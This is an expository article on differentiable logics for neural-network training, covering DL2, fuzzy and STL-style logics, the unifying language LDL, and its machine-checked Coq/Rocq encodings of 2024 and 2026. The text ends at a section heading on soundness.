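# The Logic of Differentiable Logics and Its Machine-Checked Proofs

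## Turning logical requirements into training losses: the logics in use by 2022

A differentiable logic is a formal language for stating requirements on a neural network, together with a rule that turns each formula into a real-valued function. Training software can use that function to push the network towards meeting the requirement. By 2022 several such logics existed. They came from different research communities and differed even in which numbers stood for true and false. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduced LDL, a single typed language in which one can define them all. From 2024 an overlapping group of researchers encoded the core of LDL in Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to examine claims that earlier papers had proved by hand or left without a full proof.

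To follow that work one needs to know the older logics, and before them the basics of how training works.

### Loss functions and gradient descent

A neural network is a function $N$ that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A network that recognizes handwritten digits, for instance, might take 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and return ten, one for each possible digit. The function depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. Training means finding weights for which the network gives good outputs on a set of examples, each an input $\mathbf{x}$ paired with a desired output $\mathbf{y}$.

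"Good" first has to become a number. A loss function assigns a penalty to the network's output on an example, and a larger penalty means a worse output. The most common choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = -\sum_{i} \mathbf{y}_i \log N(\mathbf{x})_i$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the true probability that the input belongs to class $i$, and $N(\mathbf{x})_i$ is the probability the network gives to that class. If the image shows a 7, then $\mathbf{y}$ has a 1 in the place for 7 and zeros elsewhere, so the sum reduces to a single term, minus the logarithm of the probability for 7. The loss is about 0.11 if the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives it 0.1.

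Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight $\theta_i$ the software computes the partial derivative of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up and the others stayed put. It then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i}$$

The constant $\eta$ is the learning rate, and training repeats the step many thousands of times. Where the loss is flat, its derivative is zero and the weights don't change, however high the loss is. The values of a numerical version of a logical requirement should therefore agree with truth and falsity, and its slopes should lead the weights toward satisfying the requirement. Much of the difference between the logics comes from the difficulty of achieving both at once.

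### Requirements that the data do not enforce

The cross-entropy loss has a term for each training example and none for the inputs in between. A network can score almost perfectly on its examples, and on fresh test images of the same kind, and still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels. The usual way to state that this must not happen is ε-δ robustness. Given a particular input $\mathbf{v}$, it requires

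$$\forall \mathbf{x}.\ \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \|N(\mathbf{x}) - N(\mathbf{v})\|_\infty \le \delta$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in a list. The requirement is that if no pixel of $\mathbf{x}$ differs from the matching pixel of $\mathbf{v}$ by more than ε, then no output of the network may differ by more than δ between the two inputs.

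A network can fit its data well and still never meet such a requirement. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, trained classifiers on several image collections and tested a requirement similar to ε-δ robustness, under which the network must give the correct class a log-probability above a fixed threshold for every valid image within ε of a given one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 99.56% of images correctly and met the requirement on 0% of them. When they added the requirement to the training, accuracy was 99.60% and the requirement held on 99.96%. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at 92.18% while the share meeting the requirement rose from 0% to 99.95%.

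Training for other requirements reduces accuracy more. One such requirement, a Lipschitz condition, limits how fast the outputs may change as the input changes. On a collection of clothing images, training for it raised the share of cases that met the condition from 0% to 98.64% but cut accuracy from 92.79% to 81.10%. When a requirement covers every image in a region, nobody can test them all individually, so such percentages don't show whether violations remain.

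Property-guided training is the general name for adding a requirement to the training objective. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, write the requirement as $\forall \mathbf{x}.\ \mathcal{P}(\mathbf{x}) \rightarrow \mathcal{S}(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is a condition on inputs and $\mathcal{S}$ a condition that may mention the network. The objective, which they take over from the DL2 work, is then

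$$\min_{\theta} \left[ \max_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{P}}} \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}(\mathbf{x}) \right]$$

where $\mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the set of inputs that satisfy $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}$ is a loss derived from $\mathcal{S}$. For robustness, $\mathbb{H}_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the small box of images around $\mathbf{v}$. The inner maximum picks out the image in the box that breaks the output condition worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that this worst case becomes less bad.

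Neither optimum is exact in practice. For each training example in a small batch, Fischer and colleagues search for a bad input by projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and moves any point that leaves the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. They then update the weights using the loss at the inputs they found. In all their experiments they also kept a cross-entropy term so that the network still had to fit the data. They handled the region by projection because, if the loss contains one term for "close to $\mathbf{v}$" and another for "breaks the output condition", the two terms usually have very different sizes, and gradient methods end up optimizing only one of them. Even with projection, the inner search made each pass through the data roughly ten times slower for requirements over a region, compared with about two times slower for requirements that mention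 only training examples.

All of this requires a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{S}}$, which is easy to invent for a single inequality. But requirements are often compound. In another experiment by Fischer and colleagues, the network sorted photographs into 100 classes that fall into 20 groups (baby, boy, girl, man and woman make up "people"), and the requirement was that each group's total probability be either very small or very large. This is a conjunction of twenty disjunctions. Training with it on unlabelled images raised the share of test images that met the requirement from 74.80% to 90.85%, and accuracy from 45.20% to 47.40%. Turning such a formula into a loss requires numerical counterparts of "and", "or" and "not", and the logics differ in which counterparts they use.

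The logics also differ on whether a larger number means more true or less true. From here on, larger means truer, so the loss to minimise is the truth value with its sign reversed.

### DL2: adding up violations

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic", starts from comparisons between numbers. The two sides of a comparison can be any real-valued expressions that have derivatives almost everywhere, including outputs of the network. In the original version every formula receives a non-negative penalty $L$, and 0 means that the formula holds:

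$$L(t \le t') = \max(t - t', 0), \qquad L(t \ne t') = \begin{cases} \xi & \text{if } t = t' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$L(\varphi \wedge \psi) = L(\varphi) + L(\psi), \qquad L(\varphi \vee \psi) = L(\varphi) \cdot L(\psi)$$

The constant $\xi$ can be any positive number. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) reports that its size had no significant influence in the original experiments. Fischer and colleagues prove that $L(\varphi) = 0$ exactly when $\varphi$ holds. This follows from the rules because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero if any factor is zero.

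Under the convention used here, the truth value is $-L$, so DL2's truth domain, the set of numbers it uses as truth values, is 0 and everything below it, with 0 for true. Conjunction is still addition, $a + b$. Disjunction becomes $-ab$, with a minus sign because the product of two negative numbers is positive. For $M$ disjuncts, the formula is $(-1)^{M+1} a_1 a_2 \cdots a_M$.

Suppose two comparisons in DL2 fail by 3 and by 4, so their truth values are −3 and −4. Their conjunction has the value −7 and their disjunction −12, so the disjunction is falser than either part. If the comparisons fail by 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the disjunction has the value −0.12 and is truer than either part. Only the value 0 has a fixed logical meaning. The size of a negative value depends on the scale of the quantities in the formula.

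Negation is translated by rewriting the formula rather than by a separate rule, moving each negation inward until a comparison absorbs it. For example, $\neg(\varphi \wedge \psi)$ becomes $\neg\varphi \vee \neg\psi$, and $\neg(t \le t')$ becomes $t' < t$, which is shorthand for $t' \le t$ together with $t' \ne t$. Implication has no rule of its own either, since $\varphi \rightarrow \psi$ is an abbreviation for $\neg\varphi \vee \psi$.

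Fischer and colleagues argued for this design with an example in which two numbers $x_0$ and $x_1$, both between 0 and 1, are required to equal 1, and the search starts at 0.2 for each. Probabilistic Soft Logic, an earlier system, uses the expression $\max(x_0 + x_1 - 1, 0)$. This is zero at the starting point and stays zero under any small change, so gradient descent cannot move from there. The DL2 penalty, $|x_0 - 1| + |x_1 - 1|$, falls steadily as either number rises. The Probabilistic Soft Logic expression is the Łukasiewicz conjunction, one of several conjunctions in fuzzy logic.

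### Fuzzy logics as losses

Fuzzy logics are far older than neural-network training. Their truth values run from 0, completely false, to 1, completely true, and their original use was reasoning with vague terms such as "tall". van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, asked which of the many fuzzy connectives make workable losses. Negation is $1 - a$ throughout their study. A conjunction may be any t-norm, that is, any function of two truth values that ignores their order and grouping, never falls when an input rises, and returns $a$ when it combines $a$ with 1. Each conjunction $T$ then fixes a disjunction through De Morgan's law, $S(a,b) = 1 - T(1-a, 1-b)$. Four of the resulting pairs matter for LDL:

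| Logic | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | "And", "or" for 0.6 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $\max(a, b)$ | 0.6, 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(a + b - 1,\ 0)$ | $\min(a + b,\ 1)$ | 0.3, 1 |
| Yager | $\max\left(1 - ((1-a)^p + (1-b)^p)^{1/p},\ 0\right)$ | $\min\left((a^p + b^p)^{1/p},\ 1\right)$ | 0.5, 0.92 (with $p = 2$) |
| Product | $ab$ | $a + b - ab$ | 0.42, 0.88 |

The Yager connectives have a parameter $p \ge 1$. At $p = 1$ they coincide with Łukasiewicz's, and as $p$ grows they approach Gödel's.

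The network's outputs serve as the truth values of the simplest statements. In the running example of van Krieken and colleagues, a network is given a picture of two objects and assigns a confidence of 0.9 that object 1 is a chair, 0.95 that object 2 is part of object 1, 0.5 that object 2 is a cushion and 0.1 that it is an armrest. The background knowledge includes the rule that the parts of a chair are cushions or armrests. With the product connectives, and with "for all" computed by multiplying over all pairs of objects, the rule has a truth value of 0.612. The largest derivative of this value, about 0.77, is with respect to the confidence that object 2 is a cushion. A gradient step on the loss therefore raises that confidence more than any other, which is roughly the correction a person would make.

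The choice of connective determines whether such corrections occur at all. Gödel's minimum passes a gradient only to its smallest input, so evaluating every part of a formula gives a training signal for only one of them. The Łukasiewicz conjunction has the flat region from the DL2 example, which grows quickly with the number of conjuncts. van Krieken and colleagues prove that with $n$ inputs the gradient is nonzero on only a fraction $1/n!$ of the possible input values, which is half of them for two conjuncts and one in 120 for five. In their experiments with partly labelled data, the largest improvements came from non-standard mixtures of connectives that no longer obey the usual logical laws.

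### The STL-style logic: a conjunction built for learning

Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as the position of a robot. Its basic statements have the form $h(\mathbf{x}) \ge 0$, and the number $h(\mathbf{x})$ is the truth value. Its size is the margin by which the statement holds or, if the number is negative, fails. The truth domain is the whole real line, and the negation of $a$ is $-a$. The traditional conjunction is the minimum, as in Gödel's logic, and it has the same weakness for learning. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, set out to replace it with a conjunction that has shadow-lifting, their term for the property that raising the value of one conjunct raises the value of the whole.

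Shadow-lifting was one of six properties on their list. They also wanted the sign of the conjunction to match its truth, and equal conjuncts to combine to their common value whatever the order. The result should lie between the smallest and the largest conjunct, and it should scale along with its inputs. Finally, the conjunction should be continuous, and its gradient should be continuous too wherever a single conjunct is the smallest. To meet all six they defined the conjunction of $a_1, \dots, a_M$ in three cases. Write $a_{\min}$ for the smallest conjunct and $\tilde a_i = (a_i - a_{\min})/a_{\min}$ for the relative distance of $a_i$ from it, and give each conjunct the weight $w_i = e^{-\nu |\tilde a_i|}$, where $\nu$ is a positive parameter. Then

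$$\text{and}(a_1, \dots, a_M) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i w_i \cdot a_{\min} e^{\tilde a_i}}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } a_{\min} < 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\sum_i w_i \cdot a_i}{\sum_i w_i} & \text{if } a_{\min} > 0 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } a_{\min} = 0 \end{cases}$$

When $a_{\min} > 0$, every conjunct holds, and the formula is a weighted average of their values. The smallest value has weight 1, and larger values have less weight the further they lie above it. With the parameter $\nu = 3$, as in the published experiments, the conjunction of 1 and 2 is about 1.05.

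When $a_{\min} < 0$, at least one conjunct fails. The formula then replaces each $a_i$ with $a_{\min} e^{\tilde a_i}$, which is always negative, before averaging, so that a few large positive values cannot outweigh the failure as they could in a plain average. For example, the conjunction of −2 and −1 is about −1.86. As $\nu$ grows, the weights of all but the smallest conjunct go to zero, so the formula approaches the minimum. Disjunction follows from De Morgan's law by negating the inputs, applying the conjunction, and negating the result.

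Unlike ordinary "and", this conjunction is not associative, so the result depends on how the inputs are grouped. With $\nu = 3$, combining 2 with 2 first and then with 1 gives 1.05, combining 1 with 2 first and then with 2 gives 1.11, and combining all three at once gives 1.09. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity deliberately, because it would let equal values merge. The lists 1, 1, 1.1 and 1, 1.1, 1.1 would then both reduce to 1, 1.1 and receive the same score, although the second represents more progress. Their conjunction therefore takes any number of inputs at once instead of being built up from pairs.

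The value of the conjunction can also fall when one of its conjuncts becomes more true. If one conjunct stays at −1 while the other rises from −1 to 1, the conjunction starts at −1, is about −0.93 when the other conjunct reaches −0.5, and falls back to −0.998 when it reaches 1. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that every conjunction with all six of their properties must behave this way for some inputs.

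The evidence that this trade-off is worthwhile comes from one simulated task, in which a robot had to keep returning to two nearby regions, with 25 runs for each setting. Learning with the new conjunction met the requirement 20 to 25% sooner than learning with the minimum. But when the robot started without guidance, learning with the new conjunction found a feasible solution in only 60% of runs, compared with 84% for the minimum. With weak or strong guidance, both succeeded every time. The robot was trained by reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, so the result does not necessarily hold for image classifiers. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (2022), a forerunner of LDL, adapted the connectives to requirements on networks and compared them with DL2 and the fuzzy logics.

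### Obstacles to a direct comparison

Values from different logics are not directly comparable, because 0 means true in DL2, completely false in a fuzzy logic, and the border between true and false in the STL-style logic. For the output half of the robustness requirement, with δ at 0.1, DL2 and the STL-style logic both assign −0.2 if the outputs differ by 0.3. If the outputs differ by only 0.04, DL2 assigns 0, its maximum, while the STL-style logic assigns 0.06, a value that continues to rise as the difference shrinks. The fuzzy logics, as van Krieken and colleagues set them up, assign no value in either case because they have no comparisons between numbers. LDL later had to add some.

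The logics differ more deeply in how they treat negation. In the fuzzy and STL-style logics, the value of "not φ" is a function of the value of φ. No such function can exist in DL2. For example, $1 \le 5$ and $4 \le 5$ both hold and have the value 0, but their negations, $5 < 1$ and $5 < 4$, fail by 4 and 1 and have the values −4 and −1. The function would have to map 0 to both −4 and −1, so DL2 has to compute a negation from the formula itself. A theorem that gives the value of every formula's negation in terms of the formula's own value therefore has no direct counterpart in DL2.

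The STL-style conjunction requires a change in the grammar. Ślusarz and colleagues point out that a language for the other logics needs only a conjunction of two formulas, whereas this one needs a separate conjunction for each number of conjuncts. The logics therefore did not share a syntax, even on the small fragment of "and" applied to basic statements.

The robustness requirement, which motivated much of the work, contains vectors, a network applied to a vector, and a quantifier over infinitely many inputs. Van Krieken and colleagues restrict their formulas to predicates and leave out functions, noting that related systems do model them. A network can compute how true "object 1 is a chair" is, but the expression $N(\mathbf{x}) - N(\mathbf{v})$ cannot be written in their language. DL2 has such expressions but no quantifiers. Its training procedure handles "for all" by searching for a bad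 input, so the translation from formula to loss does not include it.

The fuzzy logics can quantify over finite collections of objects, treating the quantifiers as long conjunctions or disjunctions. For a collection that is infinite or too large to go through, van Krieken and colleagues suggest evaluating a random sample, and they concede that a formula's truth value then depends on the sample. The STL-style logic can treat "always" as a conjunction over moments in time, but it cannot quantify over images.

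To find out which logic trains more robust networks, an experimenter therefore had to fill in the missing parts of each by hand, and the outcome would depend on those additions as well as on the logic. Ślusarz and colleagues attribute this problem to papers that did not clearly separate the language, its numerical meaning and the training method. Published proofs could also be incomplete. For lack of space, Varnai and Dimarogonas wrote out the proof of their main theorem only for conjunctions with a negative minimum and left the positive case to the reader, saying it followed the same pattern.

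A proof assistant is a program that rules out gaps of this kind. The user writes definitions and a theorem in a formal language, then supplies a proof, often through commands that fill in routine steps. The program checks that each step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the definitions and from results it has already checked, so a case left to the reader counts as unproved. It cannot check whether the definitions are the right ones. Affeldt and colleagues found no agreed definition of soundness in the literature and had to propose one; soundness is roughly the claim that a formula whose number counts as true really is true. A proof assistant also cannot detect a slip in a definition. The printed text of their 2024 paper gives the distance between two images as the largest of the differences $\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{y}_i$, without the absolute value, so a pixel of $\mathbf{x}$ could fall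 below its counterpart in $\mathbf{y}$ by any amount without increasing the distance. A proof assistant would accept correct proofs about that formula as readily as proofs about the intended one.

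## Encoding the language in Coq, 2024, and its revision in 2026

Ślusarz and colleagues first tried to determine with pen and paper which logic has which properties. Affeldt and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that attempt, say they turned to Coq because the pen-and-paper work got bogged down in low-level case analysis and produced some errors. Coq also had the libraries they needed, MathComp for algebra and MathComp-Analysis for limits and derivatives. An earlier encoding of differentiable logics in another proof assistant, Agda, was made for Vehicle, a language for stating requirements on networks and compiling them for training and verification. That encoding did not cover shadow-lifting, which requires a large library of analysis.

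### Formulas as a data type

To prove anything about LDL in Coq, one has to define its formulas as a data type, by listing every permitted way to build one. LDL has several kinds of expression, so Affeldt and colleagues first define its types: Booleans (the type of formulas), real numbers, vectors of a given length, indices into such vectors, and functions from vectors of one length to vectors of another. The expressions come next. Five of the eleven clauses, slightly reordered and in simplified notation, are:

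```
Inductive expr : ldl_type -> Type :=
| ldl_real : R -> expr Real
| ldl_cmp  : comparison -> expr Real -> expr Real -> expr (Bool x)
| ldl_and  : list (expr (Bool x)) -> expr (Bool x)
| ldl_not  : expr (Bool def) -> expr (Bool def)
| ldl_app  : expr (Fun n m) -> expr (Vector n) -> expr (Vector m)
```

The first line declares a family of data types, one for each LDL type, so `expr Real` contains expressions for real numbers and `expr (Vector 10)` contains expressions for vectors of length ten. Each later line gives a rule for building an expression, with the inputs before the last arrow and the result after it. `ldl_real` turns a real number into an expression. `ldl_cmp` takes a comparison sign and two real-valued expressions and returns a formula. `ldl_and` takes a list of formulas and returns their conjunction. `ldl_app` applies a function to a vector, and because `n` occurs twice, the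 vector's length must match the function's input length.

The language is intrinsically typed, so Coq rejects an ill-typed expression as soon as someone enters it. Coq rejects "3 and 5 ≤ 7" because `ldl_and` accepts only formulas and 3 is a number. It also rejects an expression that feeds 783 pixels to a network that takes 784, or one that looks up the eleventh entry of a vector with ten. The usual alternative is a data type of raw expressions, including ill-typed ones, with separate rules that pick out the well-typed ones. Each logic's interpretation function, the rule that gives every expression its numerical meaning in that logic, would then have to handle ill-typed expressions, and every theorem would need the extra assumption that its formula is well typed.

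The encoding makes induction harder. To prove a claim about all formulas by induction, one proves it for the simplest formulas and then shows that each building rule preserves it. Coq generates an induction principle for every data type, but for a rule like `ldl_and`, which takes a list of formulas, the generated principle does not let one assume that the claim holds for the formulas in the list. Affeldt and colleagues therefore had to state and prove their own.

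The Coq encoding uses lists for conjunction and disjunction because the STL-style conjunction is not associative. Every other logic also has list versions of both, although only the STL-style logic had them originally.

The `x` in the extract is a flag, either `def` or `undef`, that records whether negation is available. DL2 needs it because the value of a DL2 formula does not determine the value of its negation. `ldl_not` accepts only formulas with the flag `def`, and a conjunction must carry the same flag as all its members, so a formula with the flag `undef` cannot contain a negation at any depth. The flag is also useful for the STL-style logic, which has negation, because some of its theorems, such as soundness, hold only for formulas without negation.

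A clause not shown above allows any Coq function from vectors to vectors to serve as a network. The encoding has no layers, weights or training, and it does not require the function to have derivatives. The distance between two outputs is also a function that the user supplies, so the theorems about "and" and "or" don't depend on its definition. The absolute value missing from the printed formula, which is also missing in the 2026 paper, therefore does not affect these theorems, though it would affect a claim about robustness itself.

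### From formulas to numbers

Each of the six logics (DL2, the four fuzzy logics and the STL-style logic) has its own interpretation function, which works through a formula from the outside in. For DL2, the clause for conjunction computes the values of the members and adds them. A seventh function gives every formula its ordinary truth value, so that this value and the one from a logic's own interpretation can be compared in theorems.

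All six numerical interpretations map formulas to the type of real numbers, although the truth domains of DL2 and the fuzzy logics are only part of the real line. Coq's type checking therefore does not guarantee that a fuzzy value lies between 0 and 1. That requires a separate proof, and attempting it exposed errors in the earlier definitions.

The constants True and False caused a smaller problem. In a fuzzy logic they are 1 and 0. In DL2 True is 0, but the natural value for False is $-\infty$, and in the STL-style logic the natural values are $+\infty$ and $-\infty$, which are not real numbers. Affeldt and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of each of these two logics. One maps formulas to the extended real numbers, which include the infinities. The other uses only real numbers and sets True and False to values that satisfy the theorems, 0 and −1 for DL2 and 1 and −1 for the STL-style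 logic. These values are arbitrary, and a DL2 comparison that fails by 4 now has a lower value than False. The language includes the constants only because all the logics share one syntax, and Affeldt and colleagues note that the STL-style logic could do without them.

Its conjunction was the hardest definition to write, since it combines exponentials, sums, a quotient and a minimum. They split it into separate functions for when the smallest conjunct is negative and when it is positive, which let them prove facts about each case on its own.

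### What the core leaves out

The 2023 language also had quantifiers, lambda expressions and let expressions. A lambda expression defines a function inside the language, such as "the function that takes $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{v}$", and a let expression names something for later use. Affeldt and colleagues dropped all three to study soundness, the laws of the connectives and differentiability in a simpler core language. Dropping lambda and let does little to limit what the language can express, because one can write a definition out in full wherever its name occurs.

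They left out implication for a different reason. The connectives take lists and need not be associative, so implication cannot always be read classically. They suggest that $p \Rightarrow q$ can stand for $\neg p \vee q$ in a logic whose conjunction and disjunction are associative. DL2 is associative, but its encoded version has no negation. The original DL2 rewrites negated comparisons instead, which requires the comparison $\ne$. The grammar printed in the 2024 paper includes $\ne$, but the Coq definition offers only $\le$ and $=$, so the encoded DL2 cannot use this rewriting.

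The most important omission from the Coq core is the quantifiers, "for all" and "there exists". Ślusarz and colleagues had motivated LDL by pointing out that no earlier differentiable logic formally covered enough of first-order logic to express robustness, and they claimed the extension of the syntax to first-order logic as a main contribution. The Coq core also has no variables of its own. In the Coq version of the robustness requirement, $\mathbf{x}$ is a Coq variable that stands for some vector, and the formula covers only the output half. The file declares ε alongside δ, but the formula does not use ε. One can still prove a Coq theorem that begins "for all $\mathbf{x}$", but that "for all" belongs to Coq's own logic, and no interpretation function turns it into a number.

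The 2024 Coq theorems therefore cover only part of LDL as Ślusarz and colleagues published it, a core without quantifiers made of comparisons, connectives, vectors and function application. This core includes what DL2-style training needs to translate, because such training turns only the output condition into a loss. But the theorems do not support claims about how LDL assigns a value to a quantified formula. *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq* (Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question separately.

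### Order, grouping and repetition

In ordinary logic, "and" does not depend on the order of its parts, on how one groups them, or on whether one of them occurs twice. These laws are commutativity, associativity and idempotence. For a differentiable logic each becomes an equation between numbers. With $[\![ e ]\!]$ for the value of $e$ in the chosen logic, and for all formulas $p, p_0, \dots, p_M$ and every reordering $\pi$ of the positions, they are:

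$$\begin{aligned}
\text{commutativity:}\quad & [\![ \textstyle\bigwedge(p_0, \dots, p_M) ]\!] = [\![ \textstyle\bigwedge(p_{\pi(0)}, \dots, p_{\pi(M)}) ]\!] \\
\text{associativity:}\quad & [\![ \textstyle\bigwedge(\bigwedge(p_0, p_1),\, p_2) ]\!] = [\![ \textstyle\bigwedge(p_0,\, \bigwedge(p_1, p_2)) ]\!] \\
\text{idempotence:}\quad & [\![ \textstyle\bigwedge(p, \dots, p) ]\!] = [\![ p ]\!]
\end{aligned}$$

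The definitions for disjunction are analogous. The false statement $1 = 2$ illustrates how idempotence can fail. The fuzzy logics in LDL give $r_1 = r_2$ the value $1 - |(r_1 - r_2)/(r_1 + r_2)|$, cut off at 0, with a special case when the denominator is zero. For $1 = 2$ this is 2/3. DL2 and the STL-style logic both give −1. The last column of the table shows the value of $1 = 2$ conjoined with itself.

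| Logic | Commutative | Associative | Idempotent | $1 = 2$, then "$1 = 2$ and $1 = 2$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | yes | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | no | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Yager ($p = 2$ in the example) | yes | yes | no | 0.67, 0.53 |
| Product | yes | yes | no | 0.67, 0.44 |
| DL2 | yes | yes | no | −1, −2 |
| STL-style | yes | no | yes | −1, −1 |

Where idempotence fails, stating a requirement twice gives it more weight in training, intentionally or not. This might be acceptable or even useful if whoever writes the specification knows about it. Affeldt and colleagues suggest that DL2 could suit specifications that avoid negation and treat $p$ and "$p$ and $p$" as different requirements.

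Only Gödel's logic satisfies all three laws, and it lacks shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas had already argued that no conjunction can combine shadow-lifting with both associativity and idempotence. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) states the failures of idempotence in the Łukasiewicz, Yager and product logics as separate theorems, each asserting that some formula changes its value when conjoined with itself. This requires a formula whose value is neither 0 nor 1, and the paper uses $1 = 2$, which has the value 2/3.

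The effort behind a "yes" in the table varies a great deal. For DL2, the whole proof of associativity is one line:

```
by rewrite /=/sumR ?big_cons ?big_nil !addr0 addrA.
```

This unfolds the conjunctions into sums, removes the zeros left over from the ends of the lists, and applies `addrA`, the library's theorem that addition is associative.

The same statement for Yager's logic takes about 100 lines. To see where they go, write $u$, $v$ and $w$ for the amounts by which three truth values fall short of 1. The conjunction of the first two falls short by $(u^p + v^p)^{1/p}$, or by 1 if that is smaller. As long as the cap of 1 plays no part, adding the third gives

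$$\left(\left((u^p + v^p)^{1/p}\right)^p + w^p\right)^{1/p} = (u^p + v^p + w^p)^{1/p}$$

and the grouping has disappeared. But cancelling the root against the power is valid only for numbers that are not negative, so the proof must first establish that no truth value exceeds 1. The cap adds further cases. If $u^p + v^p$ is greater than 1, the first grouping gives the value 0, and one has to show that the second grouping does too. A textbook could deal with this in a few sentences. In Coq each condition needs its own justification, and Affeldt and colleagues put the length down to the technical properties of the library's power function. They had some help from `lra`, a command that proves linear inequalities automatically. The finished theorem assumes only that $p$ is positive.

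### The 2026 encoding

In 2026 the same five researchers published a revised encoding, now in Rocq. They wanted to fit the logics into residuated lattices, ordered algebras that logicians have long used to study fuzzy logic. Such an algebra has two kinds of conjunction and an implication matched to one of them, so the researchers had to add connectives to the language.

The revised language has $\wedge$ and $\vee$, which are the minimum and maximum in most of the logics, and a second pair, $\odot$ and $\oplus$, for the connectives particular to each logic. Łukasiewicz's $\max(a + b - 1, 0)$ and DL2's addition, for example, were written as $\wedge$ in 2024 and are written as $\odot$ in 2026. The theorem about $\wedge$ in the old files is therefore now about $\odot$. It is still one line long, and the proof for Yager still takes about 100 lines. Implication is now a connective with its own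 numerical rule in each logic that includes it.

Not every logic has every connective, and a single flag could no longer keep track of them. The Boolean type now carries four:

| Logic | Negation | Implication | $\odot$ and $\oplus$ | $\wedge$ and $\vee$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four fuzzy logics | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| STL-style | yes | no | no | yes |

Two of these settings, which come from the printed definitions, may be confusing. The definition for DL2 switches $\wedge$ and $\vee$ off, but elsewhere in the paper they mean minimum and maximum in DL2, and the algebraic results rely on them. Individual theorems can set the flags differently, so this mismatch does not by itself undermine a proof. The STL-style conjunction takes the place of $\wedge$ although it is not a minimum. The symbol is only syntax, so any law it obeys must be proved for each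 logic.

The revision also replaced lists with finite functions. A conjunction of $n$ formulas is now a function that assigns a formula to each of the numbers $0, \dots, n-1$. In the same simplified notation as before, the building rule is:

```
| dl_and : ('I_n -> expr (Bool x y z l_def)) -> expr (Bool x y z l_def)
```

Here `'I_n` is the type of natural numbers below `n`, and `l_def` means that $\wedge$ and $\vee$ are available. The other three flags, `x`, `y` and `z`, can have any value. In a proof by induction, the assumption about the members is now that the claim holds at every position $i$. With lists, it had to cover every formula in the list, and proofs repeatedly needed membership checks. According to Affeldt and colleagues, the change removed about 650 lines and made their induction principle much simpler, without fundamentally changing what the language can express.

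They also added functions of two arguments, such as vector subtraction, which often appear in practical requirements. Because the language includes implication, a logic that interprets implication can express both halves of the robustness requirement in a single formula for a given $\mathbf{x}$. Quantifiers, lambda and let are still missing, for the same reason as in 2024.

### Size and source files

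The 2024 development has 4,281 lines. The revised one has 9,372 by the published count, nine more than its listed files add up to. Grouped by subject, they divide as follows:

| Part | Lines in 2024 | Lines in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to the MathComp libraries | 1,324 | 1,265 |
| Language and general definitions | 417 | 681 |
| The four fuzzy logics | 731 | 1,590 |
| DL2 | 470 | 532 |
| STL-style logic, including its limit STL_∞ in 2026 | 1,339 | 1,918 |
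| Proof calculi | none | 3,377 |

Nearly a third of the lines in the 2024 code are general mathematics that the libraries lacked, including L'Hôpital's rule, which has since moved into MathComp-Analysis. The STL-style logic takes up slightly more lines than this general mathematics, and more than the four fuzzy logics and DL2 together. The fuzzy logics are similar enough to share some of their proofs. Most of the growth by 2026 comes from the proof calculi (systems of rules for deriving formulas), which the 2024 code did not have.

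Since Coq has checked the proofs, a reader has to judge only the definitions and the theorem statements, which are a small part of the code. In 2024, a single 417-line file, `ldl.v`, contained the language, all its interpretations and the definition of shadow-lifting.

The files are public under the permissive MIT licence in the GitHub repository formal_LDL. The repository's archived record, *Formalisation of Differentiable Logics in Coq* (Ślusarz, Affeldt and Bruni, 2024), gives its creation date as 21 April 2023 and lists the project as active. The record also identifies a fixed snapshot in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, so anyone can recheck the proofs against the version that the 2024 paper cites. The 2026 paper gives only the address of the same repository. A saved copy of the GitHub page for *Formalisation of Differentiable Logics in Coq* shows the latest change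 on 19 February 2025. The page lists no numbered releases, and its description still covers only the 2024 files, not the proof calculi.

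## Soundness, from paper proofs to checked proofs

Training with a differentiable logic is meant to raise the value of a formula. The logic is sound if a formula whose value counts as true really is true. Between the 2023 paper and the 2024 Coq files, the definition of soundness changed, Yager's logic turned out to be unsound, and the STL-style logic gained a partial soundness result.

### The 2023 definition: provability in LJ

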